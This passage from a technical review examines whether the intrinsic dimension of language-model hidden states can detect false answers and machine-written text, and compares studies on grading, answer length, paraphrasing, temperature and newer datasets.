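Wang and colleagues also found that the hidden state at the end of an answer is often a poor choice for detecting false answers. The Llama model tended to keep writing after it had answered, and sometimes repeated itself or contradicted its first sentence. Using the hidden state from the end of the first sentence instead raised the trained network's average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875. The ID of the chosen layers hardly changed, so the level of a layer's ID is a poor guide to how well it separates true answers from false ones.

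### Grading and answer length

The same study also tested Yin and colleagues' local ID as a detector. It did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.530 for Llama and 0.558 for Mistral. On TriviaQA, where Yin and colleagues had reported 0.771, it scored 0.499 and 0.497.

One possible reason is the way the two studies decided which answers were true. Yin and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the question is where the Great Barrier Reef is, and the reference is "Queensland". The reply "The Great Barrier Reef is located off the coast of Queensland" is correct, but only one of its 11 words matches, so it scores 0.17 on the usual form of ROUGE-L. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true only if it scored at least 0.5, which no answer longer than three words can reach when the reference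 is one word.

Under such grading, longer answers are more likely to be marked false, so any measure that rises with length will look like a good detector. For *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), people graded 200 answers, many of them chosen because ROUGE and a language model used as a judge disagreed about them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the human graders was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14.

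They then compared several detectors, grading answers with both ROUGE and the judge. They didn't test local ID, but they did test effective rank, an entropy-based linear dimension. Its average AUROC fell from 0.765 with ROUGE to 0.638 with the judge for a Llama model, and from 0.765 to 0.611 for a Mistral model. Semantic entropy's average changed less, rising from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and falling from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral.

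False answers also tend to be longer than true ones, even when the judge labels them. With worked examples in the prompt, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Effective rank, a linear measure of dimension, scored 0.678 and 0.697, and its correlation with length was between 0.76 and 0.80, so it adds almost nothing beyond length.

Length is a less certain explanation for Yin and colleagues' results. They repeated part of their test with a different grader, a model that checks whether the reference answer implies the generated one, and local ID still scored 0.781 on TriviaQA. But this grader may also penalize longer answers, because a short reference doesn't imply their extra details, even if those details are correct. Yin and colleagues did not compare true and false answers of equal length.

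The models and the layer could also have contributed to the drop. Yin and colleagues used Llama-2, while Wang and colleagues used newer models trained to follow instructions, for which the highest-ID rule often selects a late layer. Text after the answer is a less likely cause. When Wang and colleagues cut the Llama model's answers to the first sentence, semantic entropy improved from 0.531 to 0.749, but local ID improved only from 0.530 to 0.584. A decisive test would apply both kinds of grading to the same answers at every layer and compare only answers of similar length. Without such a test, the early advantage of local ID over semantic entropy is weak evidence that false answers have a higher dimension.

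### Machine-written text in 2023

To distinguish machine-written text from human writing, Tulchinskii and colleagues ran passages of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of each passage's token embeddings from how the length of their minimum spanning tree grew as more tokens were included. With so few tokens, the estimate from a single run could vary by up to 35%, so they averaged several runs.

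Human-written text in most European languages had an average dimension of about 9, and Chinese and Japanese text about 7. The average for text from language models was about 1.5 lower in each language. Since human texts in the same language typically differed from their mean by about 1, the two groups overlapped. For detecting ChatGPT text in ten languages, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83.

False accusations are harmful, so Tulchinskii and colleagues also set each detector to flag only 1% of human-written texts. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that each detector caught at that setting, before and after a program called DIPPER paraphrased them.

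| Generator | Spanning-tree ID | Levina–Bickel ID | OpenAI's detector | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25 / 28 | 24 / 20 | 22 / 15 | 70 / 5 |
| OPT | 28 / 30 | 27 / 22 | 11 / 10 | 14 / 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 / 41 | 47 / 33 | 30 / 16 | 0 / 0 |

DetectGPT compares the probabilities a language model assigns to a text and to slightly altered versions of it. It worked well only on text from GPT-2, the model it used to compute these probabilities, and even there it failed after paraphrasing. The spanning-tree estimate was robust to paraphrasing, presumably because changing words and sentence order doesn't make a text's tokens vary in more directions. But it missed about 60% of the GPT-3.5 texts and over 70% of the others.

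The ID detector's main advantage was that its accuracy varied less between kinds of text. It was between 77% and 86% accurate in every combination of training and test text. A RoBERTa classifier trained on examples was at least 99% accurate on the kind of text it had seen, but between 39% and 69% accurate on another kind, such as forum posts instead of encyclopedia articles. When only the model generating the text changed, however, the RoBERTa classifier was still more accurate than the ID detector, at 93% or higher.

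The ID detector was also less biased against people writing in English as a second language, but it still wrongly flagged 26% of their essays, compared with 58% for OpenAI's detector and 52% for GPTZero, a commercial detector. All three wrongly flagged less than 1% of native speakers' essays. After GPT-4 polished the second-language essays, the ID detector flagged only 7.7% of them. GPT-4's edits had apparently raised the essays' dimension, an early sign that text from newer models might not have the low dimension of text from older ones.

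### Newer models and other collections

*LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of human and machine-written texts in English and Russian, provides the clearest later test. Its 38 generators range from GPT-3.5 to 2025 models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each machine-written text has a human counterpart on the same topic, and the prompts asked for similar lengths. Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues used the same RoBERTa model and the same kind of dimension as the 2023 study, but found the opposite gap in English, where human texts averaged 9.19 and machine-written texts 9.91.

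Tolstykh and colleagues also list averages that Gritsai and colleagues had measured for earlier collections. If the dimensions of human and machine-written texts both follow bell curves, the averages and spreads give the probability that a random human text has a higher dimension than a random machine-written one. *Short-PHD* (2025), which adapts the detector to short texts by inserting off-topic content, also assumes bell curves. In the 2023 study, the probability was 78% for English text by ChatGPT.

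| Collection | Human | Machine | Human text higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 9.80 | 9.38 | 54% |
| SemEval 2024 | 9.65 | 9.42 | 54% |
| GhostBuster | 9.84 | 9.76 | 52% |
| LLMTrace, English | 9.19 | 9.91 | 39% |
| M4 | 7.26 | 8.59 | 29% |
| MGTBench | 8.77 | 9.97 | 23% |

The gap in dimension between human and machine-written text has almost vanished in three collections and reversed in the other three. *Short-PHD* still relies on human text having the higher dimension, so it would do worse than guessing wherever the gap has reversed. Texts that mix human and machine-written passages are even harder to detect. In a second part of LLMTrace, their dimension averaged 9.26, compared with 9.27 for purely human texts.

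Tolstykh and colleagues measure similarity with a different score, the difference between the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. They take its low value as a sign that the two groups are hard to tell apart. But two bell curves of equal width score 0 however far apart they are, so the averages and spreads are more informative.

Pedashenko and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2023 study, agree that the gap has narrowed for newer models, citing *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2024). But newer models can't be the whole explanation, because the largest reversal is in MGTBench, which first appeared in 2023. The choice of texts matters as well. Tulchinskii and colleagues had found nearly the same dimension for encyclopedia articles, stories and forum answers, but Pedashenko and colleagues found differences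 between genres larger than the original gap of 1.5.

The settings used to generate a text also affect its dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3-8B write 10,000 texts each at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common. In the base version, trained only to predict text, the dimension rose quickly up to a temperature of 0.8 and then levelled off. In the version trained to follow instructions, it rose slowly throughout. The base version often repeated itself at low temperatures, and repetition lowers the dimension.

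This suggests that the 2023 detector partly measured repetition, which is rare in text from newer models. It also means anyone can shift the estimate by changing the temperature. Tulchinskii and colleagues had acknowledged that text generated at a high temperature has a higher average dimension than human text, so detecting it would require a new threshold.

LLMTrace averages old and new generators together, and none of these collections includes models from 2026. It is therefore unknown whether text from current models has a higher or lower intrinsic dimension than human text, and a detection threshold from 2023 isn't safe to use on it.

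### What ID adds to length and surprisal

Detecting false answers and detecting machine-written text require different data. To judge an answer, a detector needs the hidden states of the model that wrote it and a reference set of hundreds or thousands of other answers. The answer can be a few words long because it supplies only one point. To judge whether a person or a model wrote a text, a detector uses only the points from that text's tokens, and any open model can supply the hidden states. Pedashenko and colleagues set a minimum of 150 tokens, which rules out most answers to factual questions. Both tasks also need labelled examples to set a threshold.

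For machine-written text, ID probably contains information that surprisal and length don't. Pedashenko and colleagues found only a weak correlation between ID and average surprisal per token, and in 2023 ID worked on paraphrased text where a probability-based detector failed. However, that extra information includes genre and variety of vocabulary, which don't identify the author. For false answers, there is less reason to expect ID to add information, because effective rank closely followed length and local ID did poorly in the later test.

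A direct test would be to train one classifier on length, average surprisal and vocabulary, train a second on the same features plus ID, and compare them on generators or questions not used in training. None of the studies described here reports this comparison.
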